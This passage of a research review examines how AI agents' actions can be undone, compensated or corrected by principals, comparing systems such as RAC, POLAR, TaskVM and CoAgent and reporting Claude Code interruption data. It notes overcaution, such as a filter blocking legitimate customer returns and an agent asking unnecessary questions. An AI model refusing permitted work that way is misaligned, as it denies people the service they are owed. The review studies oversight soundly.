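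Changing a value in SQLite raised a different problem, because the database had already committed the change by the time the tool reported back, so its rollback command had nothing to reverse. The researchers could still write back the old value if they had saved it. If the agent had changed a price from 10 to 12, for example, the system would restore 10 only if the price was still 12. This worked when nobody had touched the value or when someone had changed a different row. If someone had since changed the same value, the system kept the newer value.

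Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software around the tool. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. An agent therefore can't tell from the name of the action whether closing a tab will discard someone's draft.

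These tests show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi, who work for the company that publishes the classification, picked cases likely to reveal exceptions and tested them only locally, with invented data. The work is a preprint, so other groups have yet to check it.

### Compensating after a failure

Some researchers have built undo into the agent system. The systems they tested start undoing work when something fails, but a correction may come when every step has gone as planned. For example, booking a room for the wrong date produces no error message to trigger the undo.

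*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method to groups of language-model agents. A language model writes an agent for each step of a task and a second agent to compensate for that step. The system logs what each agent does and how the steps depend on each other, and a separate agent checks the results. If a check fails, the system finds the affected steps, compensates for them and replans that part of the work. In the event example, it should therefore leave the undated badges alone.

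Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four language models on four scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, Pat is driving two guests from an airport to a wedding when an accident triples travel times at 1 pm. DeepSeek R1 replanned without accounting for what Pat had already done. Its new plan had Pat leave for the airport just after 1 pm, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. SagaLLM guards against this error by keeping a log of completed actions that later planning can't change. An agent correcting a wrong date needs such a log for the same reason.

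The tests provide little evidence about undoing, because the tasks are timetables in which cancelling a planned journey carries no penalty. Chang and Geng also present worked examples rather than success rates. Their table shows a plan by OpenAI's o1 that gets everyone to the wedding on time, although they write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly. Their formula for the delay gives the same arrival time as o1's plan. Pat had driven 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip that began at 12:50, and the formula triples the remaining 30 minutes, so the whole drive takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes and ends at 2:30.

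*STRATUS* describes a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services. According to *POLAR*, the system treats each attempted repair as a transaction, saving a checkpoint first and recording its actions on a stack. It then keeps or undoes the repair based on a score for the severity of the failure. For example, if three services were down before the repair and five are down afterwards, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, starting with the latest, and the system can try something else.

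In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, the researchers found that undoing and retrying was key to solving complex problems. However, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, notes that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. The method also relies on the score to detect mistakes, so a repair that restored the services but deleted a customer's records could pass. Such a score also wouldn't get worse if an event-planning agent booked a room for the 12th instead of the 19th, so the principal's correction would have to trigger the undo.

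*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery separately from the agent's own reasoning. The software logs every tool call. If a call fails, it retries the call when the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If that fails too, it compensates for all completed calls, starting with those that depend on others. It takes the details it needs from the log, such as the booking reference for a flight it has to cancel. Finally, it adds a summary of the rollback to the agent's context, so the agent has a record of what it did and what the software undid.

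This is closer to restarting than to SagaLLM's selective method. In the event example, RAC would cancel the badges along with the room if it had a way to cancel them.

### How well compensation worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents built with LangGraph. On customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, RAC and SagaLLM both scored at least 97%, but these scores count handing a request to a human as a success. On the telephone company's tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of them, while RAC scored 99% and completed 99%. RAC also used 76% more tokens on these tasks.

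The researchers added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the first, machines break down temporarily, so the agent only has to try again. In the second, they break down permanently, and the agent has to give up without leaving a mess. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

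| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Failed group booking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but in the group booking, the clearest test of undoing finished work, it succeeded in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues attribute the declines with GPT-5.4 to hallucination, but three runs are too few to tell whether they are right. Even so, recovery depended partly on the language model, because in these runs RAC used the model to identify which tool would reverse each action. Developers can instead pair actions with reversing tools by hand, but the researchers didn't report group booking results with such pairs. They propose that suppliers include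 the pairs in their tools' descriptions.

The comparison with SagaLLM needs some caution too. SagaLLM's published code didn't run properly, and Perera and colleagues got no reply from its developers, so they repaired it themselves. They put RAC's advantage in time and tokens at 1.5 to 8 times or more in the paper, but at 10 times or more in the conference abstract. On one of the easier problems, one table shows RAC succeeding in all three runs with Gemini and another shows it succeeding in only one.

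If RAC can't find a compensating action, it assumes that the original action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and point out that no compensation system could have helped in such a case. But an agent that has paid a non-refundable deposit of 200 still needs to know that the money is gone so that it can report the loss, and this rule treats the payment as if it were as harmless as a search. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which leads to unnecessary questions but doesn't hide losses.

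### Refusing actions that have no undo

A system can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* describes a filter that does this using a manually written list of the actions that reverse each tool's effects. An action with an exact inverse scores between 0 and 1, depending on how confident the person who wrote the list is in that inverse. For a compensating action, the filter multiplies this confidence by the share of the value that would be preserved. An action that can't be undone or compensated for scores 0. If recovery takes several steps, the filter uses the lowest score among them. It refuses any action that scores below 0.80.

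Suppose the confidence is 0.9 throughout. Booking a room with a 10% cancellation fee scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent may go ahead. With a 20% fee, the score is 0.72 and the filter blocks the booking. It always blocks a non-refundable deposit.

The researchers tested the filter on the same three kinds of customer service with six language models. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. For the four weaker models, it added 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) on airline tasks, but it mostly lowered scores on shop tasks, by up to 0.24. The shop actions it blocked most often included returning and exchanging delivered goods, which customers legitimately ask for.

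Even the gains on airline tasks may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In one variant, the researchers removed every category except exact inverses, which was empty for the airline, so the filter refused nearly every change. This variant gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The weaker models may have done better just because the filter stopped them from making changes. The researchers also never carried out the proposed reversals or measured whether the blocked actions would have caused harm.

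Asking for approval is less drastic than refusing. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs and found that an agent would have had to ask 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have produced 1,895 requests. Saving copies of private files to make edits to them reversible would have avoided only one request, because hardly any of the recorded actions were such edits. In these tasks, classifying actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of requests, though it could still make them more informative.

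### Restoring a checkpoint without paying twice

Many agent systems save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. A checkpoint holds the agent's context and perhaps its files, but not the state of outside systems such as a bank. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays a deposit of 200 and then crashes. When the system restores the checkpoint, the agent finds the deposit on its to-do list and no record of having paid it, so it pays again. A payment service may recognize a repeated request by its number, but this doesn't help if the restored agent generates a new number.

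*ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call, including details such as the amount and the recipient. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record. It ignores details that normally change between runs, such as request numbers and times, and looks for differences in what the agent is trying to do. The system then responds in one of three ways:

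- If the new call has the same purpose as the old one, the system returns the recorded response and doesn't carry out the call again.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, the system blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier record, and requires it to start an explicitly separate branch of the work.
- If the call would reuse a credential that the agent has already used up, the system warns the agent first.

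After a crash, the agent should usually repeat what it was doing, so returning the old receipt is right, but after a correction it should do something different. Suppose the agent goes back to a point before the deposit and now tries to pay 200 to the same venue for the 19th. Only the date differs from the recorded payment. If the language model comparing the payments treats the date as a minor detail, the agent receives the receipt for the 12th and may conclude that it has booked the 19th. If the model treats the date as part of the payment's purpose, the agent learns about the earlier payment before making another and can ask the venue to transfer the money.

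There is little evidence so far about how well undoing an agent's actions works. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which sets out formal rules for resuming an agent, reports that *ACRFence* supports its account of the danger with a demonstration and a survey of reported software problems. *Resume Means Resume* also describes Crab, a system that restores an agent's whole working environment and supplies saved responses so that the agent doesn't repeat finished actions. Both approaches prevent an agent from making the same payment twice but don't recover the original payment.

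### What an undo button may promise

A person who presses "undo" needs to know which effects will remain. In TaskVM, Yang and colleagues' system for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications, the interface must not present an irreversible step as undoable. TaskVM labels actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. It also locks irreversible items and displays the reason.

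In the event example, such a preview would show that the draft can be restored, the room can be cancelled for 50, the invitations need a second email, and the deposit is lost. The principal would then know the consequences of moving the event to the 19th before ordering it.

Yang and colleagues first tested TaskVM on 36 automated tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. TaskVM met all the requirements in 21 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two agents that used the same model without it, but it took about twice as long as the better of the two. In trials that required the agent to restore an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six. The other agents, which had no restore command, failed in all eight of their trials. In a separate set of 18 harder tasks, TaskVM failed only once, in a rollback that required compensation.

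They then asked 37 people to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs, so the agent behaved the same way in each. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, and two used it in the chat window.

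However, the participants' interventions were no more successful with TaskVM, as 12 of 35 were correct with each interface when the researchers checked them at the point of intervention. TaskVM may therefore have made people feel more in control without helping them correct the agent, and extra trust is useful only if the agent is reliable. The study compared two complete interfaces, so it also can't show whether people noticed the warnings about irreversible steps or acted differently because of them.

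## Theory and experiments on several agents changing the same system

An action is harder to undo once someone else has built on it, and agents that share a system build on each other's work all the time. A correction can also reach some agents in a group and miss others, a problem that a single agent doesn't have. The earlier results on groups and interruptions concerned training, while this section covers how trained agents stay consistent during one task.

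### Three sources of inconsistency

Suppose three agents are arranging the event. One books the room, one writes to the guests and one orders the food. They can end up working against each other in three ways:

- Only some of them have received the correction. The principal moves the event to the 19th and tells the booking agent, but the catering agent orders food for the 12th.
- Two principals have given different orders. The head of events moves the event to the 19th, while the finance director, who doesn't want to lose the deposit, tells the catering agent to keep to the 12th.
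- All of them have the same order but different views of the world. Everyone knows the event is on the 19th, but the invitation agent read the venue's address before the booking agent switched to another venue.

Better message delivery would fix the missed correction but not the conflict between the two principals, because sending both orders to everyone would only spread the disagreement. Someone has to decide whose order prevails, and software often lacks the information to do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how a person may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a booking agent, which calls a tool. Existing permission systems typically check only the most recent caller and lose the rest of the chain.

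Tallam proposes keeping the whole chain and giving each agent only the powers that everyone above it in the chain also has. If the head of events may spend 5,000 and the planning agent 1,000, the booking agent can spend at most 1,000. This limits what each order can authorize, but if both principals have the right to set the date, both orders pass the check, and the organisation still needs a rule about which one counts.

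### Stale reads, lost updates and stale corrections

Inconsistent views of the world are an old problem in databases, where many programs read and change the same records at once. Managing such overlaps is called concurrency control. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are really failures of concurrency control. (They are a different group from the developers of TaskVM.) Their examples include three that matter here:

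- Stale read: agent A reads a configuration file and writes a program that uses the addresses in it. Meanwhile, agent B changes the addresses. A's program is correct for a file that no longer exists.
- Lost update: two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves the whole file. The later save erases the earlier agent's work without either agent noticing.
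- Stale correction: agent A sends everyone a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

Old information can also overwrite new, as in an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025, when a delayed program replaced a newer plan with an older one.

Language models make these problems worse because they are slow. Yang and colleagues note that a tool call usually takes milliseconds, while the reasoning before it takes seconds or minutes. After an agent reads a file, other agents can change it several times before the first agent acts. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the common toolkits LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rules about which agent owns a piece of shared data and may write to it, so conflicts are discovered afterwards, if at all.

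Yang and colleagues count an agent's mailbox as part of the shared environment, so sending a message is a write to that environment. A stale correction is then a kind of stale read, because C acts on a plan that B has since changed. This is a useful way to see the timing problem, but besides supplying newer data, a correction changes what the agents are supposed to achieve.

### Isolated and shared workspaces

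The most direct evidence that concurrency control helps comes from programming. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system in which a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which others and assigns the parts to engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own copy of the project and runs tests before submitting its changes. If the changes conflict with the main version, that engineer must resolve the conflict.

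Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent on two benchmarks, one for reproducing research papers and one for writing Python libraries. The table shows the scores in percent, with the single agent's first.

| Model | Reproducing papers | Writing libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 59.1 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 → 36.1 | 42.3 → 57.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 42.9 → 46.5 |

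In every comparison, CAID scored higher than the single agent but took longer. The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in Geng and Neubig's abstract are both for MiniMax 2.5, the model that gained most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID took more than twice as long to write the libraries and cost about four times as much. The extra work alone probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because doubling the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps helped little and sometimes lowered its score.

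CAID differs from a single agent in several ways, so this comparison can't show what the separate copies contribute. Yang and colleagues cite a closer test from the same work, in which agents with isolated workspaces scored 63.3%, agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. In that test, adding agents improved the score only when their workspaces were isolated.

Separate copies prevent lost updates but not stale reads. Suppose one agent renames a function in one file while a second agent writes a call to the old name in another. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes conflicts like this, where the edits merge cleanly because they touch different files, but the program breaks. Tests catch the error only if they run the broken call. *Tracking State Footprints* also argues that a system that finds such a conflict must invalidate every decision based on the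 outdated information. For example, if the second agent designed three modules around the old function, correcting the name in one line isn't enough.

Yang and colleagues' other evidence is more mixed. CodeR, another programming system, solved 22% of its tasks with a graph of which steps depend on which and 10% without it, which suggests that the order of work matters. MegaAgent finished a job in 800 seconds with groups of agents running in parallel and 4,505 seconds without, but this is evidence about speed, not conflicts. Yang and colleagues also cite SagaLLM, whose tests consist of a few worked examples.

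### Failures with other causes

Yang and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the failures in another benchmark to concurrency. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information until they all had the right answer. In one of the simplest tasks, the agents had to find the largest of a set of numbers, and each agent had only some of them. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average.

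Yang and colleagues attribute premature submissions, 37.2% of the failures, to a lack of synchronization, and failures to agree, another 29.9%, to conflicting states. But no agent in this benchmark could change another's data, and the agents worked in rounds, receiving each message at the start of the round after it was sent. An agent that answered too early could have waited for another round, so it had usually misjudged how much it knew. Yang and colleagues limit their argument to agents that share changeable data, and say that systems with separate inputs may have other bottlenecks.

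Three people worked on both papers, but *Silo-Bench* offers a different explanation: the agents often gather enough information and then fail to combine it. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% for partial correctness but succeeded only 62% of the time. With 50 or more agents on the hardest tasks, every attempt failed, though partial scores were still 8–16%. These gaps are only rough evidence, because partial correctness on the simplest tasks is the share of agents whose answers come close to the truth, which doesn't show what information the other agents had.

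Estimates from other systems also depend on what counts as a concurrency failure. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which 36.9% of failures involved misalignment between agents, which can include misunderstandings as well as stale reads. *S-Bus* cites an analysis of 200 recorded runs in which consistency errors accounted for 23–31% of failures in systems built with LangGraph. Concurrency control should therefore prevent some coordination failures, but nobody has shown that it would prevent most of them.

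### Joint intentions

Long before language models, researchers asked what obligations team members have to each other when a goal changes. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by following signs and rules, with drivers in a convoy, who share a goal and need to know whether it still applies.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy of two drivers to show why it isn't enough for each to intend to do his part. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer lead, and his own intention doesn't stop him from speeding off. Even if this never happens, the convoy can fail if A makes an unexpected turn, because B may wrongly conclude that A has given up and make other plans.

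Their solution is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal p for a reason q if:

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both of them want it to become true; and
- until they mutually believe that p is achieved, is impossible or has lost its reason q, each of them either pursues p or, having found out privately that p is achieved or impossible, tries to make this mutually believed.

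A mutual belief is one that two agents both hold, that each believes the other holds, and so on. Levesque and colleagues prove that an agent that privately discovers the goal has been achieved or is impossible drops that goal but adopts a new goal of informing its partner, which it keeps until the partner knows.

A correction changes q, the reason for pursuing the goal p. If p is an event on the 12th and q is that the principal wants it on that date, moving the event to the 19th makes q false. Under the 1990 definition, an agent has a duty to inform the others only when a goal has been achieved or is impossible. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* uses a version that also covers goals that have become irrelevant, so it applies directly to a booking agent that has heard about the new date.

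Tambe built a duty to inform teammates into simulated helicopter pilots after a series of failures in 1995 and 1996. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home without telling the rest of the company, which stayed at the battle position. In another, one pilot processed its orders early and left while the others were still at base. Some orders got lost because the commander sent them while the recipients were busy. Tambe's team first added a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. The replacement system, STEAM, has about 300 general rules for teamwork, and its agents weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk that the team will lose coordination without it. A later formal study, *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), uses the term "miscoordinated termination" for cases in which some agents know that the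 team has reached its goal and others don't.

This duty covers cases that a rule about data would miss. Such a rule can alert an agent when someone changes a file it has read. But if the principal tells only the booking agent about the 19th, no shared file changes, so the catering agent gets no alert. Under a joint commitment, the booking agent has to tell the catering agent. The duty applies only within a team, so agents with unrelated tasks still need a rule about data, because they may interfere with each other without either having a reason to send a message.

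Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach mutual belief, which is doubtful if messages can get lost. The sender needs a reply to know that its message arrived, the recipient needs to know that the reply arrived, and so on without end. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg, 2023) shows that teams can often coordinate with less than mutual belief. If the members don't have to act simultaneously, each needs the relevant beliefs only when it acts. The catering agent can learn about the 19th after the booking agent does, as long as it learns before ordering the food, whereas two aircraft avoiding a collision have less room for delay.

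The theory also requires each member to keep working until it hears otherwise, even if it suspects that its partner has dropped the goal. Levesque and colleagues defend this because the partner has promised to say if it drops the goal, and a team whose members gave up at the first doubt would achieve little. The rule makes sense for a driver who risks only a few wasted miles, but an agent with the same suspicion should ask before it pays a non-refundable deposit.

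### Serializable work and corrections

Concurrency control aims to make work serializable, which means the result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order. Suppose the event has a budget of 1,000, and one agent sets aside 200 for flowers while another sets aside 300 for music. If one finishes before the other starts, 500 remains, whichever goes first. If both read 1,000 and then write back 800 and 700, the budget ends at 700 or 800, which neither order could produce.

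However, agents' actions can be serializable even when one of them follows an instruction that has already been corrected. If the catering agent orders food for the 12th just before it reads the correction, the result is the same as if it had finished its work before the principal changed the date. A database would accept this, because the result only has to match some sequence in which the transactions run one at a time. Serializability keeps the agents consistent with each other, but to make them follow her new instruction, the principal also needs a rule that the correction takes effect before any further action.

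### Locking and optimistic retry

Locks are one way to make work serializable. An agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads, so that others can read it but not change it, and an exclusive lock on everything it changes. In the usual version, two-phase locking, it holds its locks until it has finished. A deadlock occurs when two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds. The system then has to stop one agent, undo its work and start it again.

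The alternative is optimistic retry, known to database engineers as optimistic concurrency control. Each agent works without locks and keeps its changes private. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone else has changed what it read. If not, the system publishes the agent's changes. Otherwise, the system discards them and the agent starts again.

Locks and optimistic retry both waste time when an agent reasons for minutes. As with long database jobs, a lock keeps everyone else waiting, and with optimistic retry, an agent may reason for five minutes and then have to discard the result.

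*CoAgent* points out that agents also read far more than they need. They search whole projects or list every service in a system before making a small change. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone changes any given item while the agent works. If the agent has read five items, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 30 items, it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Most of those changes may not matter to the agent's task, but an ordinary optimistic check treats them all as conflicts.

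A more selective check can avoid some of this waste. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three checks, which reject an action if anything has changed, if anything the agent read has changed, or if a specific condition no longer holds. If an agent wants to book a room for 40 people and the guest list grows from 38 to 39, only the last check lets the booking go ahead. But that check misses problems its condition doesn't cover, so if it only tests the number of guests, it won't detect that the new guest needs step-free access.

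Both classical methods also need a way to keep changes provisional or undo them. A running computer system often can't provide this, because there is only one copy and a change has to take effect before the agent can see whether it worked.

### The canary anomaly

*CoAgent* illustrates the problem with two agents that manage a cluster, a group of computers that run a company's online services. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update has given the wrong image to three services, including one called geo. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. Agent B has to prepare a canary release of geo, a copy that will later receive a small share of the users so that engineers can spot problems early. The canary must use the same image as geo.

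| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update gives three services the wrong image |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the services and finds the three |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still wrong |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the wrong image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents report success, but the canary still has the wrong image. This could not have happened if one agent had finished before the other started. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four faulty services and repaired them all. B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B would have to come first, but A made its list before B created the canary, so A would also have to come first.

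Nothing looks wrong at this point, because the canary isn't running yet. The fault shows only when users reach the canary. A changed three existing services and B created a new one, but each relied on something the other then changed. The agents were already changing different things, so telling them to do so wouldn't have helped.

In its final check, A saw the new canary and decided that it was outside its task. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image, so *CoAgent* goes a little too far in saying that no stronger model would have acted differently because each step was correct when the agent took it. Relying on an agent's care would still be risky, since another change can always arrive after the last check.

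### An order fixed in advance

*CoAgent* gives each agent a place in a fixed order before work begins, but lets them all work at the same time. It aims to produce the same final result as if the agents had worked one after another in that order. When an agent reads something, the system shows it the changes by agents earlier in the order and hides those by later agents. If an earlier agent then changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the work that depended on it.

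In another run of the canary task, A came before B. When A repaired geo after 15.7 seconds, the system sent B a notice with the new image. B reread geo's image, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The rest of B's work stayed as it was.

Notices go in only one direction because two-way notices can keep agents busy forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on. If A comes first in the order and only B is notified, A sets x to 4 and is finished. B sets y to 4, learns that x is now 4, and changes y to 2, the same result as if B had started after A finished.

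Sometimes an agent changes something before the agent that was supposed to go first. Suppose a stock count is 100, and A has to add 10 before B doubles it. If B acts first, the count becomes 200, and adding 10 would make it 210. The system therefore undoes B's change, applies A's to get 110, and reapplies B's to get 220, as if A had gone first. It can undo B's change because each tool has registered an inverse. If B had instead set the count to 500, the system could leave that value in place, because the count would also have ended at 500 if A had gone first.

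Some actions, such as sending external mail or making a payment, can't be undone, so the system holds them until every earlier agent has finished. For example, the second agent can draft an invitation at any time but can't send it while the first agent might still change the date.

### Results on ten workloads

The researchers tested *CoAgent* on five office tasks and five tasks on a live cluster. They paired each task with a second one that would conflict with it, and ran every pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. A run was correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The table shows average speed and token use relative to running the agents one after another, and the time each method took on the canary task.

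| Method | Speed | Tokens | Canary task | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s | No time saved |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locking | 1.04 | Higher | 53.1 s | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s | 0.95 restarts per run |
| *CoAgent* | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s | Some misjudged notices |

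Locking and retry prevented most errors but saved almost no time. In the canary task with locking, each agent held a read lock that blocked the other's changes. The system stopped B, which waited about 21 seconds in total and had to start again. With optimistic retry, A's repairs invalidated about 32 seconds of B's work because B had listed every service at the start.

*CoAgent* was nearly as fast as uncoordinated agents, and its share of correct runs was about five percentage points below that of serial work. These results show that it handles conflicts well, but not how much it would help in everyday use. The researchers designed every pair to conflict, which is the worst situation for locking and retry. If conflicts were rare, optimistic retry would seldom have to repeat anything. Each test also involved only two agents, and the canary task took under a minute even when they worked in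 turn. The argument for *CoAgent* assumes agents that work for minutes or hours, and a larger group working that long could produce many more notices.

### Misjudged notices and missing inverses

*CoAgent* guarantees a serializable result only under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when working alone. It must act only through registered tools that declare what they read and change. And when it receives a notice, it must correctly judge what the notice affects and repair exactly that.

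Agents misjudged the relevance of a notice in five of 100 runs. Such an error can go as unnoticed as the original anomaly, because an agent that wrongly dismisses a notice carries on as if nothing had happened. If each notice carried an independent 5% risk of error, an agent that received ten over a long task would have about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰, author's calculation). The designers expect stronger models to do better but haven't tested this.

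The requirement to declare everything is hard to meet if agents can run any command they like. *S-Bus* tries to use agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read, but *CoAgent* reports that 74% of reads in one set of programming tasks didn't appear in that traffic. The system can't notify an agent about something it has no record of the agent reading. *CoAgent* therefore has a separate agent build new tools, and this agent may inspect the shared system but not change it. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, including 12 that made changes, all of which had an inverse.

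Changes to clusters are easier to undo than most, because many settings can be returned to an earlier value. In Waghmare and Sufi's register, which covers a much wider range of tools, more than half of the tools that change something are classed as irreversible. *CoAgent* can still run such tools by holding them back, but agents that mostly send messages and make payments would then spend much of their time waiting for each other, almost as if they were taking turns.

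Changes in *CoAgent* take effect at once, so people may see a mistake before it is repaired, and even a working inverse can't undo what they saw. *CoAgent*'s guarantee covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notices, so a wrong price on a live website could mislead customers in the meantime.

The fixed order also applies to agents whose tasks stay the same, so it doesn't by itself determine what happens when a principal corrects one of them. A designer could put the principal first in the order and treat the event date as something the agents have read. Changing the date would then notify every agent that had relied on it, including the catering agent. But *CoAgent* holds irreversible actions until everyone earlier in the order has finished, so no agent could send an invitation or pay a deposit until the principal had promised to make no more changes.

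## How deployed agents are interrupted and which controls they offer

Commercial agents start work without waiting for a principal to promise that she will make no more changes, and she steps in if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often principals step in when using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface.

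### Interruptions and automatic approval

The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions and divide them into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

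Claude Code users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did in about 9%. Experienced users also checked fewer actions in advance. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it do this in about 20% of their sessions, and those with around 750 did in over 40%.

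Anthropic explains both trends by suggesting that new users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If so, as users gain experience they go from correcting the agent before it acts to correcting it later, when there may already be something to undo.

Other explanations fit the same figures:

- Some users may simply be tired of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
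- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility itself.
- The rate is per turn, not per minute. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, 9% per turn is about the same rate per minute as the beginners' 5% (author's calculation).
- The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have differed from other users from the start.

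Many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistaken instruction. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. The user changed the requirements partway through the task in only 5% of interruptions. For a user who interrupts 9% of turns, that would be about one turn in 220 (author's calculation).

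Users can also correct an agent after a turn has ended, and they do this far more often. *SWE-chat* now holds almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7%. By then the agent has carried out every action in the turn, so a stop button can't help with most of these complaints.

### How often the agent asks

An agent can avoid the need for a late correction by asking before it acts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it most often offered a choice between approaches (35%) or asked for diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

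*SWE-chat* reports the opposite order, with users interrupting in 3.5–5.2% of turns and Claude Code asking for clarification in 3.0–3.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies cover different groups of users and may also count different things. Anthropic lists requests for test results among the reasons Claude stops, but another researcher might not count them as requests for clarification. We therefore don't know whether interruptions or requests for clarification are more common. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment.

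### Whether the interruption came in time

None of these figures shows whether an interruption prevented harm. Stopping the agent just before it deletes a folder counts the same as stopping it just after. The data also leave out times when users should have interrupted but didn't. A rise from 5% to 9% could mean that users catch more mistakes or that they let the agent make more.

To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know when the agent first went wrong, what it changed between then and the interruption, and whether anyone could reverse those changes. The *SWE-chat* transcripts might contain this information for changes to files, but coding session logs rarely show who read an email or used a faulty service.

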